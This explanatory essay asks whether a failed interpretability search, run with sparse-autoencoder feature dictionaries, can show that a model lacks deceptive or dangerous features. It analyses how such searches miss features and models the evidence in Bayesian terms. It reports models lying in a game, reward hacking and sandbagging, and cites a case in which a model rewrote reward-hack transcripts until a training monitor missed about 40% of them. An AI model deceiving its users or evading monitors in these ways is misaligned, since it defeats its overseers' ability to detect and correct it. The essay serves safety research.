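# Inferring the absence of dangerous features from a failure to find them

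## How a search for dangerous features works and how it can come up empty

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict text. Its developers design the training process without specifying what the network will learn from it. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work out what a network has learned by studying its internal activity. One of the field's methods breaks that activity into a long list of components, many of which match something a person can name, such as a bridge, a bug in a program or a lie. Researchers can then search the list for signs of deception, sabotage or power-seeking. If they find none, the search has a null result.

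*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), counts "verifying the absence of a capability" among the tasks that most need mechanistic methods, because behavioural tests can only confirm that a capability is present. Whether searching a model's internals for dangerous features can verify absence depends on how the search works and on how many places it can fail unnoticed.

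### Features and superposition

A model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and each layer of the network turns every token into a list of numbers called activations, often several thousand long. One can picture the list as an arrow in a space with one dimension for each number. A feature is a variable or concept that the model represents in that space. Researchers usually assume that each feature has its own direction, so that the further the arrow extends along the "Golden Gate Bridge" direction, the more strongly the model represents the bridge. Barez and colleagues treat this assumption as a useful approximation with known counterexamples.

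Most features do not have a neuron, meaning one number in the list, to themselves. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. A leading explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has dimensions, so features have to share neurons.

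*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example small enough to check by hand. A layer has two dimensions and three features, whose directions are 120 degrees apart. The reading for each feature is how far the activation extends along that feature's direction, with negative values set to zero. If only the first feature is on, with strength 1, the raw readings are 1, −½ and −½, which become the correct values of 1, 0 and 0. If the first two are both on with strength 1, each reads ½, so both still show up, at half strength. If all three are on equally, they cancel and the activation is zero. It is also zero when no feature is on, so no method of reading the activation can tell the two cases apart.

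Such a scheme works well when features are sparse, meaning that each is off most of the time, because collisions are then rare. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) found that small networks learned arrangements of this kind in training. With five features and two dimensions, a network stored only the two most important features when the features were dense. At 80% sparsity it stored four, in opposed pairs, and at 90% it stored all five as a pentagon. Real models have far more room, since the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

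### How a dictionary comes about

To pull the features apart again, researchers train a second and much simpler network, a sparse autoencoder or SAE. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three of them on Claude 3 Sonnet, at the time the medium-sized model of the AI company Anthropic. Their SAE takes an activation $x$ and first computes a value for each of $F$ entries:

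$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + b_i)$$

Here $w_i$ and $b_i$ are numbers that the SAE learns, and ReLU replaces negative results with zero. The SAE then rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum of directions $d_i$, plus a constant $b$:

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Each entry is a latent, and the list of directions is the dictionary. Training adjusts all these numbers so as to make the loss small on average over a large body of text, the dictionary-training data:

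$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\, \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\, \|d_i\| \,\Big]$$

The squared error penalizes inaccurate reconstruction of the activation. With this term alone, the SAE could use thousands of latents at once, in mixtures that mean nothing to a reader. The second term, the sparsity penalty, increases with latent activity, so it favors using few active latents. It includes the factor $\|d_i\|$, the length of the direction, because otherwise the SAE could reduce the penalty by keeping every $f_i$ tiny and making the directions long to compensate.

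If a feature overlaps with no other and contributes an amount $a$ to the activation, a latent with a unit-length direction and value $f$ gives a loss of $(a-f)^2 + \lambda f$, where the first term is the reconstruction error and the second is the sparsity penalty. The loss is lowest at $f = a - \lambda/2$, so the latent's value understates the feature's strength, an effect researchers call shrinkage. When $a$ is below $\lambda/2$, the loss is lowest at $f = 0$, and the latent stays off even though the feature is present.

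The loss doesn't measure meaning, danger, or whether the model uses a direction. Templeton and colleagues describe it as a proxy for interpretability, their actual goal. Because the loss is averaged over the data, a latent for a concept that hardly ever appears reduces it very little. Which concepts a dictionary contains therefore depends on how rare they are and how large the dictionary is.

Their largest dictionary had about 34 million latents, of which fewer than 300 were active on an average token. About 65% of the latents were dead, meaning they never activated on a sample of ten million tokens. Many papers use "feature" both for a latent and for something the model itself represents. This does little harm when a search succeeds, but the distinction is crucial when a search finds nothing, because a model can represent something for which the dictionary has no latent.

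### How latents get their labels

Training produces each latent as an unlabeled direction. To learn what a latent responds to, researchers run text through the model, collect the passages on which the latent is most active and look for what the passages have in common. When there are millions of latents, this is too much for people to do by hand, so a language model has to do it.

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a typical procedure for describing a latent and testing the description. One language model is given up to ten of the passages that activate the latent most strongly, plus five from each quarter of its activation range, and writes a description. Another model uses only that description to predict whether the latent fires on a new passage. The test set has up to fifty passages on which the latent fires and fifty on which it does not, plus a harder batch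 on which a latent with a similar direction fires instead. The labelling prompt in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) includes ten non-activating documents alongside ten activating ones, so that the description can also reflect what does not activate the latent.

An automatic label is a guess from examples. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) repeats the advice to treat such labels only as hypotheses, and *DECODE* (2026) notes that the models that write them are prone to unfaithful explanations. One description can also fit many latents, the problem named in the title of *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026).

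Testing can change a latent's label considerably, as it did for one that Templeton and colleagues examined by hand. The latent fired on a misspelt variable name in Python and on the same mistake in two other programming languages, but not on the same misspelling in an English sentence, so "typos" was wrong. It also fired on division by zero and on invalid inputs, so "typos in code" was too narrow. They settled on a broad variety of errors in code, but nobody can examine millions of latents by hand in this way.

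### Six steps from feature to finding

For a search to find a dangerous feature, six things have to go right:

1. The model represents the feature at the layer searched.
2. The feature occurs in the dictionary-training data.
3. Training gives the feature a latent.
4. That latent fires on the audit inputs, the prompts or transcripts that the auditors examine.
5. The latent's label names the concept.
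6. A reviewer who reads the label sees the danger.

Suppose a coding assistant writes changes to a company's software and submits them by itself. In training it has acquired an internal variable that is high when the evidence suggests that no human will read a change before it goes live. Later layers use this variable, so the assistant sometimes leaves a security hole when it is high. We can call this feature "no one will check this".

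The search may cover the wrong layer. Templeton and colleagues trained their dictionaries on a single layer, halfway through the model, because they expected to find abstract features there. But the assistant might combine the hour, the project's settings and the tone of the request only in its last few layers. The middle layer would then contain those separate pieces of information but not the conclusion drawn from them. Checking the layer with a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads activations, would not settle whether the feature is there. Shi and colleagues show that when two features share one dimension with opposite signs, the best linear readout recovers only half the variance of each, however rare they are, while a nonlinear one recovers nearly all of it as they become rare. A probe can therefore score low even when the feature is present and readable by other means.

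The Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries were trained on text that resembled parts of the model's original training text and included none of the chat-format dialogue in which people use the model. If the invented assistant's dictionary was trained on similar text, the feature "no one will check this" may never be active in that text, because it concerns the assistant's own situation in the middle of a task. The dictionary might still capture the feature, though. The Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries responded sensibly to images after training on text alone, and a latent learned from discussions of a subject may also fire on live instances of it.

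Even a feature that occurs in the data may get no latent. Templeton and colleagues point out that latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together specify New York City. Similarly, one latent for code review and another for neglect could together reconstruct the assistant's activations passably, and the dictionary would have no latent for the combination. Chance also affects which features get latents. According to Barez and colleagues, two SAEs that differ only in their random starting point often share fewer than half of their latents, and rare latents vary most. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, warns that a missing latent does not prove that the variable is absent, since the layer, dictionary size, sparsity penalty or dataset may have been wrong.

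Suppose the latent exists, but the auditors give the assistant fifty tasks, all from a project whose settings require a second person to approve each change. The assistant has no reason to infer that nobody will look, so the latent stays at zero. The latent could also stay at zero when the concept is present. Barez and colleagues describe absorption, in which a general latent doesn't activate because a more specific one has taken over part of its direction. For example, a latent for words that start with S doesn't activate on "short" because a latent for the word "short" activates instead. The sparsity penalty encourages this, since one active latent incurs a smaller penalty than two. As *DECODE* observes, the general latent shows no fault when examined alone, so the usual tests of labels miss the problem.

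The latent may also fire but have a misleading label. Its strongest activations in ordinary text might come from complaints about abandoned software projects and a film scene with a sleeping night watchman, and the labelling model would then write "neglect or lack of upkeep". Something similar could easily happen with real latents. Templeton and colleagues present one for treacherous turns, in which an AI system cooperates until it is strong enough to stop. The passages that activate it most include one about companies that introduce advertising once they dominate a market and another about a prosecutor who goes back on a deal. A labeller who wasn't thinking about AI risk could reasonably have labelled it "bait and switch".

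Finally, the reviewer may overlook an accurate label. In a transcript about software, "absence of human review" reads like a description of the task. If the list is sorted by activation strength, the reviewer may never reach that label. When Templeton and colleagues asked Sonnet for the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, the latent for his team ranked 70th by activation and the one for California 97th, although both were among the five that mattered most to the answer. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), a study of models that underperform on purpose, also reports a seemingly relevant latent that did not appear in the top-activating set.

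If any of the six steps fails, the auditors report that they found no dangerous feature. They can't tell from this result which step failed, or whether there was a dangerous feature to find. Even fairly reliable steps can often miss a feature between them, because one with a 90% chance of passing each step would be found only about 53% of the time.

*What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) states the asymmetry formally. Let $\phi(s)$ be the model's representation of a situation $s$, and $p$ the instrument that reads it. If $p(\phi(s_1)) \neq p(\phi(s_2))$, the model represents the two situations differently. If the readings are equal, the model may still represent them differently, and only an instrument that preserves all the information in the representation can rule this out. For example, let $s_1$ be a change that someone will review and $s_2$ a change that nobody will review. A search that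 ends in a short list of verbal labels discards much of the representation, so equal readings don't show whether the assistant treats the two changes alike.

### Two kinds of null result

Auditors can search a dictionary in two ways. They can read through the labels for an entry on deception or sabotage and, if they find none, report that the dictionary contains no such latent. Or they can run the model on audit inputs, check which latents fire, and report that a latent for deception exists but did not fire. Templeton and colleagues had too many latents to inspect exhaustively and relied mainly on targeted prompts.

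A latent is missing when the dictionary doesn't contain it. For the invented assistant, a failure at any of the first three steps would have this result. A search by label also counts a badly labeled latent as missing, even if it is active in every transcript. A silent latent is in the dictionary but doesn't activate on the particular inputs examined. This case has the advantage that auditors can test the latent on text that ought to activate it.

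That test matters because the sensitivity of latents has received less attention than their specificity. Specificity is how reliably the concept is present when the latent fires, and sensitivity is how reliably the latent fires when the concept is present. Templeton and colleagues measured specificity, which positive findings depend on, by having a language model grade about a thousand activations for each of several latents. They found it much harder to measure sensitivity, which null results depend on. As a basic check, they confirmed that the Golden Gate Bridge latent fired on the opening sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages, but there is no such article for a concept like "no one will check this".

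DeLeeuw, Sharma and Chawla (2025), in *The Secret Agenda*, found silent latents in practice. They built a game in which lying helped a model to win, and every model family they tested lied. Latents with automatic labels about deception rarely activated during the lies. In a second test, on insider trading, the pattern of activity across unlabelled latents did separate deceptive from compliant responses, so the dictionary seems to have captured the difference in that task even though no label indicated it. They describe the results as preliminary. The deception latents may have lacked sensitivity, or they may have represented text about deception rather than the act of deceiving, which would make their labels too broad.

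### Three conclusions that people draw

People tend to confuse three claims about a model when they interpret a null result. The first is that the model lacks the concept, and the second is that it lacks the disposition, or tendency, to act dangerously in situations that favor it. The third and most modest is that the model did not use the concept on the occasions examined. Templeton and colleagues draw a related distinction between "knowing about lies, being capable of lying, and actually lying".

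Failing to find a latent for a concept is most directly evidence that the model doesn't represent that concept. For deception, that conclusion would almost certainly be false. As Templeton and colleagues remark, a model that has read countless stories of betrayal should be expected to represent deception, so a large dictionary with no deception latent would mainly cast doubt on the dictionary. A concept as narrow as "no one will check this" may really be absent, so a null result is more informative there, provided the search was reasonably good.

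If a latent does not activate, that is evidence only about whether the model used the corresponding concept on the inputs the auditors ran. Even on those inputs, the auditors measured the latent at one layer, and the model may have relied on another representation of the same concept.

People usually care about the disposition, and neither kind of null result shows directly whether the model has it. A disposition concerns what the model would do in circumstances that an audit may never produce, whereas a dictionary lists representations. The assistant could have a latent for unreviewed changes and never misuse the information. It could also leave security holes in unreviewed code without a dedicated latent, if later layers respond to the combination of "code review" and "neglect". Telling these cases apart would require tracing what the model does with its features, so Templeton and colleagues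 expect that a satisfactory analysis would have to cover the circuits those features take part in.

Finding a dangerous feature does not establish that a model is dangerous, either. A deception latent may fire because the model is lying or because it is reading about someone else's lie. When Templeton and colleagues asked Sonnet harmless questions about itself, such as what was going on in its head, the most active latents included one for AI that becomes self-aware and threatens humanity. They warn against inferring malicious goals from this, because a model might draw on the idea of harmful AI while explaining that its training was meant to make it harmless. Sonnet also planned to lie to the user when a secrecy latent was held at five times its maximum. This shows what the latent can cause when forced that high, but not how Sonnet behaves without the intervention.

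## The view that a complete catalogue would justify the inference

A search that provably missed nothing can show that something is absent. Some of the researchers who developed feature dictionaries hoped to conduct such a search by listing every feature in a model and checking each one. *Securing the Future of GenAI* (2024) calls this approach "enumerative safety" and traces it to *Toy Models of Superposition*.

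### Claims about every input

Elhage and colleagues would like to be confident that a model will never deliberately deceive or manipulate anyone, and they admit that it is unclear how one might show this. An informal essay by one of the field's founders, Olah (2023), in *Interpretability Dreams*, explains the difficulty. Machine learning normally deals in expected values, which are averages over some distribution of inputs. Let $L(x)$ be 1 if the model deceives someone on input $x$ and 0 if it does not. Testing on inputs drawn from a distribution $D$ estimates

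$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}[L(x)]$$

whereas the safety claim is that $L(x) = 0$ for every $x$.

Suppose a model lies in one conversation in a million. A test of 10,000 conversations has about a 1% chance of catching a lie, yet a service with ten million conversations a day would produce about ten lies daily. A larger test would be more likely to catch one, but not if the model lies only in circumstances that never occur in $D$, such as when it has real access to a bank's systems.

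Nobody can run a model on every input. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{100}$ different prompts of just twenty tokens. But a trained model has a fixed and finite set of features, and if all its behavior passes through them, researchers could in principle examine every one. Elhage and colleagues describe this as having a universal quantifier (the logician's "for all") over the basic units of the network's computation. Olah calls a complete set of features "a hook to enumerate over".

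A full list might also reveal dangers that nobody had thought of. Templeton and colleagues recall a dispute about a network trained on the board game Othello. Researchers first assumed the network represented whether each square held a black or a white piece. It turned out to represent whether the piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. They point out that building a dictionary of the network's features would not have required the wrong assumption.

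Superposition makes such a list hard to complete. If each neuron represented a single feature, researchers could complete the list by checking every neuron. Elhage and colleagues consider training models without superposition, finding the feature directions afterwards, or combining the two. Dictionaries find the directions afterwards, which leaves the model's performance intact. But it is hard to know how many features there are, so researchers have no clear point at which to stop.

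### The argument in premises

The argument for enumerative safety can be set out like this:

1. The model computes its behavior through features.
2. The catalogue contains every feature in the model.
3. Reviewers can judge correctly whether each entry is dangerous.
4. They find no dangerous entry.
5. Therefore, the model has no dangerous mechanism.

The second premise is needed to get from "not found" to "absent". Let $F$ be the set of features in the model and $C$ the set in the catalogue. The reviewers' work shows only that nothing in $C$ is dangerous. Extending this to $F$ requires $F \subseteq C$, which is what completeness means. Better labels and more reviewers would support the third premise, but they would not rule out dangerous features outside $C$. The first premise then connects the absence of a feature to the absence of a behavior, and critics doubt that features are the right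 units for this.

The third premise is also hard to meet. By the standard in *Securing the Future of GenAI*, a component whose behavior is unknown counts against a model, so a single latent that nobody can interpret would block approval. The largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary had about 12 million live latents, and reviewing them at one minute each would take one person about 100 working years. Olah hopes that features come in families, such as "token X in language Y", so that people could understand a long list through its structure, as they do with a large database. AI models could also do the reviewing, but Olah worries about relying on AI to audit AI, partly because the audit might then fail in the same cases as other safety methods.

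Even a safe model should be expected to represent deception, so Elhage and colleagues suggest claiming that no deception feature takes part in certain circuits, rather than that the model has no such feature. A circuit is a set of connected features that carries out a particular computation. In a customer-service model, for example, deception features might help spot fraudulent refund requests but have no influence on what the model tells customers about their rights. A claim about circuits is closer to what people want to know, but it requires a complete list of connections as well as features, because a single unlisted route from a deception feature to the model's answers could make it false.

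### Dangerous concepts are common in text

A complete catalogue looks remote. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Olah describes a dictionary of 13 million features, including features for some San Francisco neighborhoods. But Claude's knowledge also covers small coffee shops and street intersections in the city, and there must be at least a hundred such places per neighborhood. Olah infers that the model has at least two orders of magnitude more features than the dictionary contains, and compares the rarest ones to dark matter. Without a breakthrough, it may be effectively impossible to resolve features below some frequency.

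For safety, though, a catalogue only has to include the dangerous concepts, many of which are common in text, and can omit harmless ones such as coffee shops. This seems to me the best argument for the view, because it replaces completeness with a more attainable requirement.

A dictionary could learn a latent for deception even if the model might deceive its users too rarely for anyone to collect enough examples to train on, because novels, court reports and fraud warnings often describe deception. If one document in a thousand did, a dictionary trained on 100 million documents would have 100,000 examples. A latent for deception would then reduce the training loss noticeably, so the dictionary would probably learn one. If the model uses the same feature when it deceives someone, that feature would be in the catalogue before anyone had seen the model deceive.

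Templeton and colleagues express a cautious version of this hope. They suggest that a dictionary might catch specific instances of safety concerns as long as its training data include abstract discussion of them. They base this on latents such as the one for security vulnerabilities, which fires both on discussions of vulnerabilities and on code that contains one. The concepts can be surprisingly broad. A latent for software backdoors also fires on pictures of hidden cameras and of jewelry with a hidden USB drive.

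The argument has some support even for the model's representation of its own role, where one might expect it to fail. The dictionary's training data lacked chat-format dialogue, yet a latent that fires in ordinary text on dialogue and on the notion of an assistant was active across a wide range of chat prompts. When the researchers clamped it to minus two times its maximum, Sonnet answered "Who are you?" by calling itself a person. So this part of the model's self-representation has a counterpart in ordinary text. But the experiment was unlikely to find a part without such a counterpart, because the dictionary would probably have had no latent for it.

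### Understanding an act and carrying it out

All this assumes that the model uses the same feature to understand an act and to carry it out. This is plausible because networks in superposition have limited room for features, so training should often lead them to reuse a concept rather than learn it twice.

Steering experiments, in which researchers force a latent to a chosen value, provide some evidence that latents a dictionary learned from text can drive the corresponding acts. When Templeton and colleagues clamped the vulnerability latent to five times its observed maximum, Sonnet wrote a program that set aside one byte too few for a piece of text, a classic security flaw. Turning up the backdoor latent made it write code that opened a port and passed on the user's input. Clamping a latent for scam emails to ten times its maximum made it write a scam email it would normally refuse to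 write.

But this doesn't show that Sonnet uses them when it acts without intervention. A better test is ablation: setting a latent to zero during the act and checking whether the act stops. Templeton and colleagues did this for simpler tasks. In one, Sonnet read that John said "I want to be alone right now" and completed a statement of how John feels. A latent for sadness, which fires on passages about crying and grief, was one of the two latents whose ablation most affected the answer "sad". Sonnet applied a concept from its reading to a new case, but only to interpret someone else's feelings.

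Their closest case to an unforced lie supports the argument less well. When a user asks Sonnet to forget a word, it claims to have done so, although its architecture makes this impossible. Among the latents active just before the answer, the researchers noticed one for internal conflicts and dilemmas. When they clamped it to twice its maximum, Sonnet revealed the word and explained that it could not forget. They say they might not have predicted that this latent was involved. This suggests that dictionaries are a good source of hypotheses, but a reviewer looking only for labels about lying would have missed the latent. The silent deception latents that DeLeeuw and colleagues found are more direct evidence that the concept of deception in text may not be the one a model uses when it lies.

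A model is most likely to use the same features for doing something and for reading about it when the act depends on the concept. To mislead someone on purpose, a model has to keep track of what is true and what the other person will believe, and it needs the same information to follow a con artist in a novel. Olah suggests that we may only need to worry about "deliberate" failures, but concedes that it is very unclear how to capture that idea. If someone could capture it, the argument from common text would be strongest for those failures.

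A model can commit other harmful acts without a concept of harm. The flawed program that Sonnet wrote under steering is missing a "+1" that careless programmers also leave out. A model could pick up the habit from their code and reproduce the flaw without representing it as one, much as people speak grammatically without knowing what a clause is. Its dictionary might contain an excellent latent for vulnerabilities that played no part in producing the flaw. Reviewers would therefore need to know which latents influence behavior. Goel, Kauvar and Turner report some progress on this in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), finding that a latent's downstream connections predict whether it will steer the model.

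A dangerous feature may also have no counterpart in ordinary text. The invented coding assistant's "no one will check this" feature is a borderline case. People write about unsupervised exams and unattended shops, and if the assistant built its feature from that older idea, a dictionary might well capture it. But trial-and-error training might instead have taught the assistant to recognize files that its automatic grader never opened. Few people have written about that, and there may be no word for it. In that case, the frequency of deception or neglect in novels gives no reason to expect a latent for it, and the argument works only if the dictionary is fully complete.

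Adding transcripts from the assistant's own training to the dictionary-training data could help if the feature is active in them often enough. A sleeper agent, a model trained to behave well until it encounters a trigger, would be harder to deal with because whoever trains it can choose a trigger that appears nowhere else. Templeton and colleagues say they would like to study which features activate in such a model.

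### From "never" to "most"

None of these researchers thought they had met the premises. Olah called the idea "vague, highly speculative" and said there was a significant chance it would not work. A year later, Templeton and colleagues wrote that they had found nowhere near all of Sonnet's features, even in the one layer they examined, and had no estimate of the total. They thought that finding all the features in all layers with their methods would take much more computing power than training the model had. They also stressed that they had not shown any feature to be useful for safety.

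By 2025 Anthropic's stated goal was more modest. *The Urgency of Interpretability*, by its chief executive, Amodei, describes a future "brain scan" with a high probability of finding a wide range of problems, including tendencies to deceive or seek power. The company's target for 2027 is that interpretability "can reliably detect most model problems". That would be very valuable, but showing that a search usually succeeds is much weaker than showing that a model will never lie. Amodei also estimates that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. Anthropic had found over 30 million in Claude 3 Sonnet, though this figure seems to include dead latents. Olah's figure of 13 million would be little more than 1% of a billion.

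Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, moved further from the original hope. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Nanda argued for a portfolio of methods that each add some confidence that a system is safe. That December, Nanda explained in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* why the team now prioritizes tasks with a clear link to safety over complete understanding of a model. The same month, *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* defended full understanding as a goal, citing progress in finding simpler circuits that more faithfully reflect what a network does. It makes a case for continuing the research but does not supply a complete catalogue.

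Day-to-day auditing has become selective as well. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that even short transcripts can produce thousands to millions of latent activations, many of them "boring" ones about syntax or particular words. For Claude Opus 4.6, the company had compared contrasting prompts to isolate groups of relevant latents. It has since experimented with SAEs that work on the average activation over a whole turn of conversation. These methods make a search more practical by reducing how much people have to read. If such a search finds nothing, auditors can't rely on completeness and need some other reason to think it would have found a dangerous feature.

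## The view that a failed search is evidence in proportion to its power

On this view, a null result is evidence that a feature is absent, and its strength depends on how likely the search was to find the feature if the model had it. Statisticians call this probability the power of a test, and for a feature search it is the detection rate. Someone who has looked for a cat in nine rooms of a ten-room house without finding it has good reason to think it is outside, even though the search was incomplete. Looking in only one room would give them hardly any reason to think so.

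### What a null result does to the odds

Let $H$ be the hypothesis that a model has a certain dangerous feature, and let $N$ be a null result. The detection rate $d$ is the probability that the search reports the feature if the model has it. The false-alarm rate $f$ is the probability that the search reports the feature if the model lacks it. A null result therefore has probability $1-d$ if the feature is present and $1-f$ if it is absent. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities, then gives

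$$\frac{P(H \mid N)}{P(\neg H \mid N)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\neg H)} \times \frac{1-d}{1-f}$$

Each side of the equation contains odds, meaning the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 10% corresponds to odds of 1/9.

Suppose auditors think there is a 10% chance that the invented coding assistant has its "no one will check this" feature, and that their search never raises a false alarm. If the detection rate is 60%, a null result reduces the odds from 1/9 to 0.4/9, which is a probability of 4.3%. Other detection rates give very different results:

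| Detection rate | Probability of the feature after a null result |
|---|---|
| 5% | 9.5% |
| 53% | 4.9% |
| 60% | 4.3% |
| 99% | 0.11% |

The 53% is the detection rate of a search with six steps that must all succeed, each with a 90% chance. If that search finds nothing, the auditors' estimate of the chance that a dangerous feature is present falls only by half, from 10% to about 5%. To lower it to about 0.1%, each step would have to succeed about 99.8% of the time.

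False alarms weaken a null result too. If a search with a 60% detection rate also reports the feature in half of the models that lack it, a null result lowers the probability that the feature is present only from 10% to 8.2%, because only half of the models without the feature produce a null result. If the detection rate $d$ equals the false-alarm rate $f$, a null result doesn't change the probability.

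Something like this happens when auditors look for a deception latent to learn whether a model is disposed to deceive. Almost any large language model should represent deception, so a good search would find the latent in honest and dishonest models alike, and both $d$ and $f$ are close to 1. If the search found nothing, the auditors would learn very little about the model's disposition.

### Weak evidence and no evidence

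The common saying that absence of evidence isn't evidence of absence conflicts with Bayes' theorem if taken literally. Philosophers of science discuss this using the law of likelihood. Under this law, an observation favors one hypothesis over another if it is more probable under the first, and the ratio of the two probabilities measures how strongly it does so. A null result is therefore evidence of absence whenever $d$ is greater than $f$, but it may be extremely weak evidence.

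Fossils are a good example. A fossil intermediate between two species is evidence that they share an ancestor, so failing to find one must be at least weak evidence that they don't. But few organisms fossilize, and people find few of those that do. If there was only a one in a thousand chance of finding such a fossil even if the species share an ancestor, failing to find one lowers the odds of common ancestry by about 0.1%.

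A charitable reader could take the slogan to mean either that absence of evidence is usually weak evidence or that nobody has an objective measure of its strength. The second reading applies to many feature searches. Two auditors can examine the same dictionary, agree about every latent in it, and still disagree about how strong the evidence from a null result is, because one guesses a detection rate of 20% and the other guesses 90%.

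In some cases a null result is no evidence. The physicist Arthur Eddington imagined a scientist who fishes with a net of two-inch mesh and concludes that no sea creature is less than two inches long. No matter how much he caught, the catch would contain no smaller creatures whether or not the sea did, so the likelihood ratio is 1.

A dictionary can have the same limitation. Suppose a model has a feature that represents files the assistant's automatic grader never opened. If that feature is never active in the dictionary's training data and no related latent responds to it, a search will miss it even if the dictionary has 12 million latents. The same dictionary might capture common concepts such as fraud very well. Each detection rate should therefore cover one kind of feature, because a single rate for the whole search can hide a kind that the search never finds.

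### Testing the search on known cases

A broken search also finds nothing, so experimenters use a positive control, in which they run the search on a case where they know there is something to find.

Kim, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *The Mask Is Not the Model*, describe an audit in which a positive control prevented a mistake. The audit checked whether language models obey a basic rule of text generation, not whether they contain dangerous features. Under this rule, the activations for one token must not depend on later tokens. The test gives a model two sequences that differ only in the last token and compares the activations at every earlier position. Any difference means that information has leaked from the last token to an earlier position.

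Kim and colleagues' test found no difference at any layer in three models from the Falcon-H1 family. As a positive control, they inserted 24 faults into each model, and the test found none of them. The models, as loaded on the researchers' computers, produced identical outputs whatever the input, so any comparison of two inputs had to show zero difference. Without the control, they write, they would have published "three false clean verdicts". They draw no conclusion about whether the Falcon-H1 models themselves are sound. They now accept a clean verdict only if the same loaded copy of the model has passed its positive control.

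Feature searches can break in similar ways, such as when someone applies a dictionary to the wrong layer. Suppose a working search would find the assistant's feature, if it exists, 90% of the time, but there is a 20% chance that the search is broken and can find nothing. The overall detection rate is then 72%, and a null result lowers the probability that the feature exists from 10% to 3.0%. If a positive control rules out a broken search, the null result lowers it to 1.1%.

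When a model almost certainly has a feature, however, a failed search should mainly lower auditors' confidence in the search. If they are 99% sure that a model represents deception and this search finds no sign of it, they should still be about 97% sure, but the probability that the search is broken rises from 20% to about 70%. Concepts that every large model must represent can therefore serve as low-effort positive controls.

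A control only shows that a search can find things like the control. Eight other models passed their controls, and the test traced all 192 inserted faults to the correct layer. But Kim and colleagues ran these tests on sequences of 48 tokens. When they tried longer sequences and more models, they found real leaks in two released models, Zamba2 and Nemotron-H. These models process text in chunks of 256 and 128 tokens respectively, and information was leaking backwards across chunk boundaries. A 48-token sequence never reaches a boundary, so the short test would have missed both leaks however well it traced the inserted faults.

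The researchers also tried other people's methods on inserted faults. The usual check, inspecting the attention mask (the component that is supposed to block access to later tokens), found none of the 192 faults, so passing it should not reduce one's suspicion of a fault. Another method shuffles the later part of a text and checks whether the model's predictions for the earlier part change. It found 71 of 96 faults, or 74%, but it could not detect leaks that reach back only one token, because they start too far from the shuffled part. The 74% figure would therefore badly mislead someone worried about one-token leaks, which are a common error.

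An easy control for a feature dictionary is to confirm that the Golden Gate Bridge latent fires on an article about the bridge. This shows that the setup works, but it gives little reason to expect that the dictionary has a latent for the thought "no one will check this". A control closer to the dangerous case would use a model that someone has deliberately trained to behave badly, and several teams have measured detection rates on such models.

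Even a realistic control may not represent a feature or behavior that has been made hard to find. In a test described in Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), part of the company's training monitoring caught about 90% of known reward hacks, which are ways of scoring well without doing the task properly. The company then had its model Claude Mythos Preview rewrite transcripts of hacks that the monitoring reliably caught. With up to ten rounds of rewriting, and access to the monitor's reasoning between rounds, about 40% of the tested hacks fell below the threshold for a severe issue. Anthropic considers this setting unrealistically adversarial because it doesn't train its models against the monitor. Still, a detection rate measured on careless cheating may greatly overstate how often the monitoring would catch a model that hides its cheating.

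### Searching again with the same dictionary

If one search leaves too much doubt, auditors can search again. When searches are independent, the probability that they all miss the feature is the product of their separate probabilities of missing it. Three independent searches, each with a detection rate of 53%, would all miss a feature about 10% of the time, so three null results would lower the auditors' suspicion from 10% to 1.1%.

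Searches with the same dictionary aren't independent, though. If any of the first three of the six steps fails, the dictionary has no latent for the feature, and repeating the search won't add one. Auditors can redo only the last three steps, by running new inputs, writing new labels and bringing in new reviewers.

Suppose again that every step succeeds 90% of the time. The first three steps all succeed with probability $0.9^3$, or about 0.73, and so do the last three. If auditors repeat the last three steps $k$ times, independently each time, the probability that they miss the feature in every search is

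$$0.27 + 0.73 \times 0.27^k$$

For $k=1$ this is 0.47, and for $k=3$ it is 0.29. The auditors' suspicion falls from 10% to 4.9% after one search and to 3.1% after three, but it can never fall below 2.9%. This calculation overstates the effect of repeated searches when they rely on the same labels as well, as they usually do.

A new dictionary helps more, especially if it covers a different layer or was trained on different text. Two SAEs with different random starting points often share fewer than half of their latents, which makes it risky to trust a single dictionary but also makes a second more likely to contain what the first missed. A method that doesn't use dictionaries could help further, though it may still miss the feature for the same reason they do, for example if all the methods are applied to the same fifty tasks and the feature isn't active in any of them.

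### A silent latent in Claude Mythos Preview

AI developers have begun to draw conclusions from latents that do not activate. One example is in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a report on the abilities and safety tests of Claude Mythos Preview, a model that the company released only to selected partners in April.

Anthropic trained an SAE on one layer, about two thirds of the way through the model. For large-scale monitoring of training, the company picked latents for concepts chosen in advance, such as deception, reward hacking and unsafe behavior, and added some that stood out in individual transcripts. It recorded each latent's highest activation in a sample of transcripts and flagged transcripts at the 99th percentile relative to a calibration set. An automated pipeline then grouped the flagged transcripts and removed groups in which a latent fired for an uninteresting reason, such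 as the model reading about deception. People reviewed the most concerning groups.

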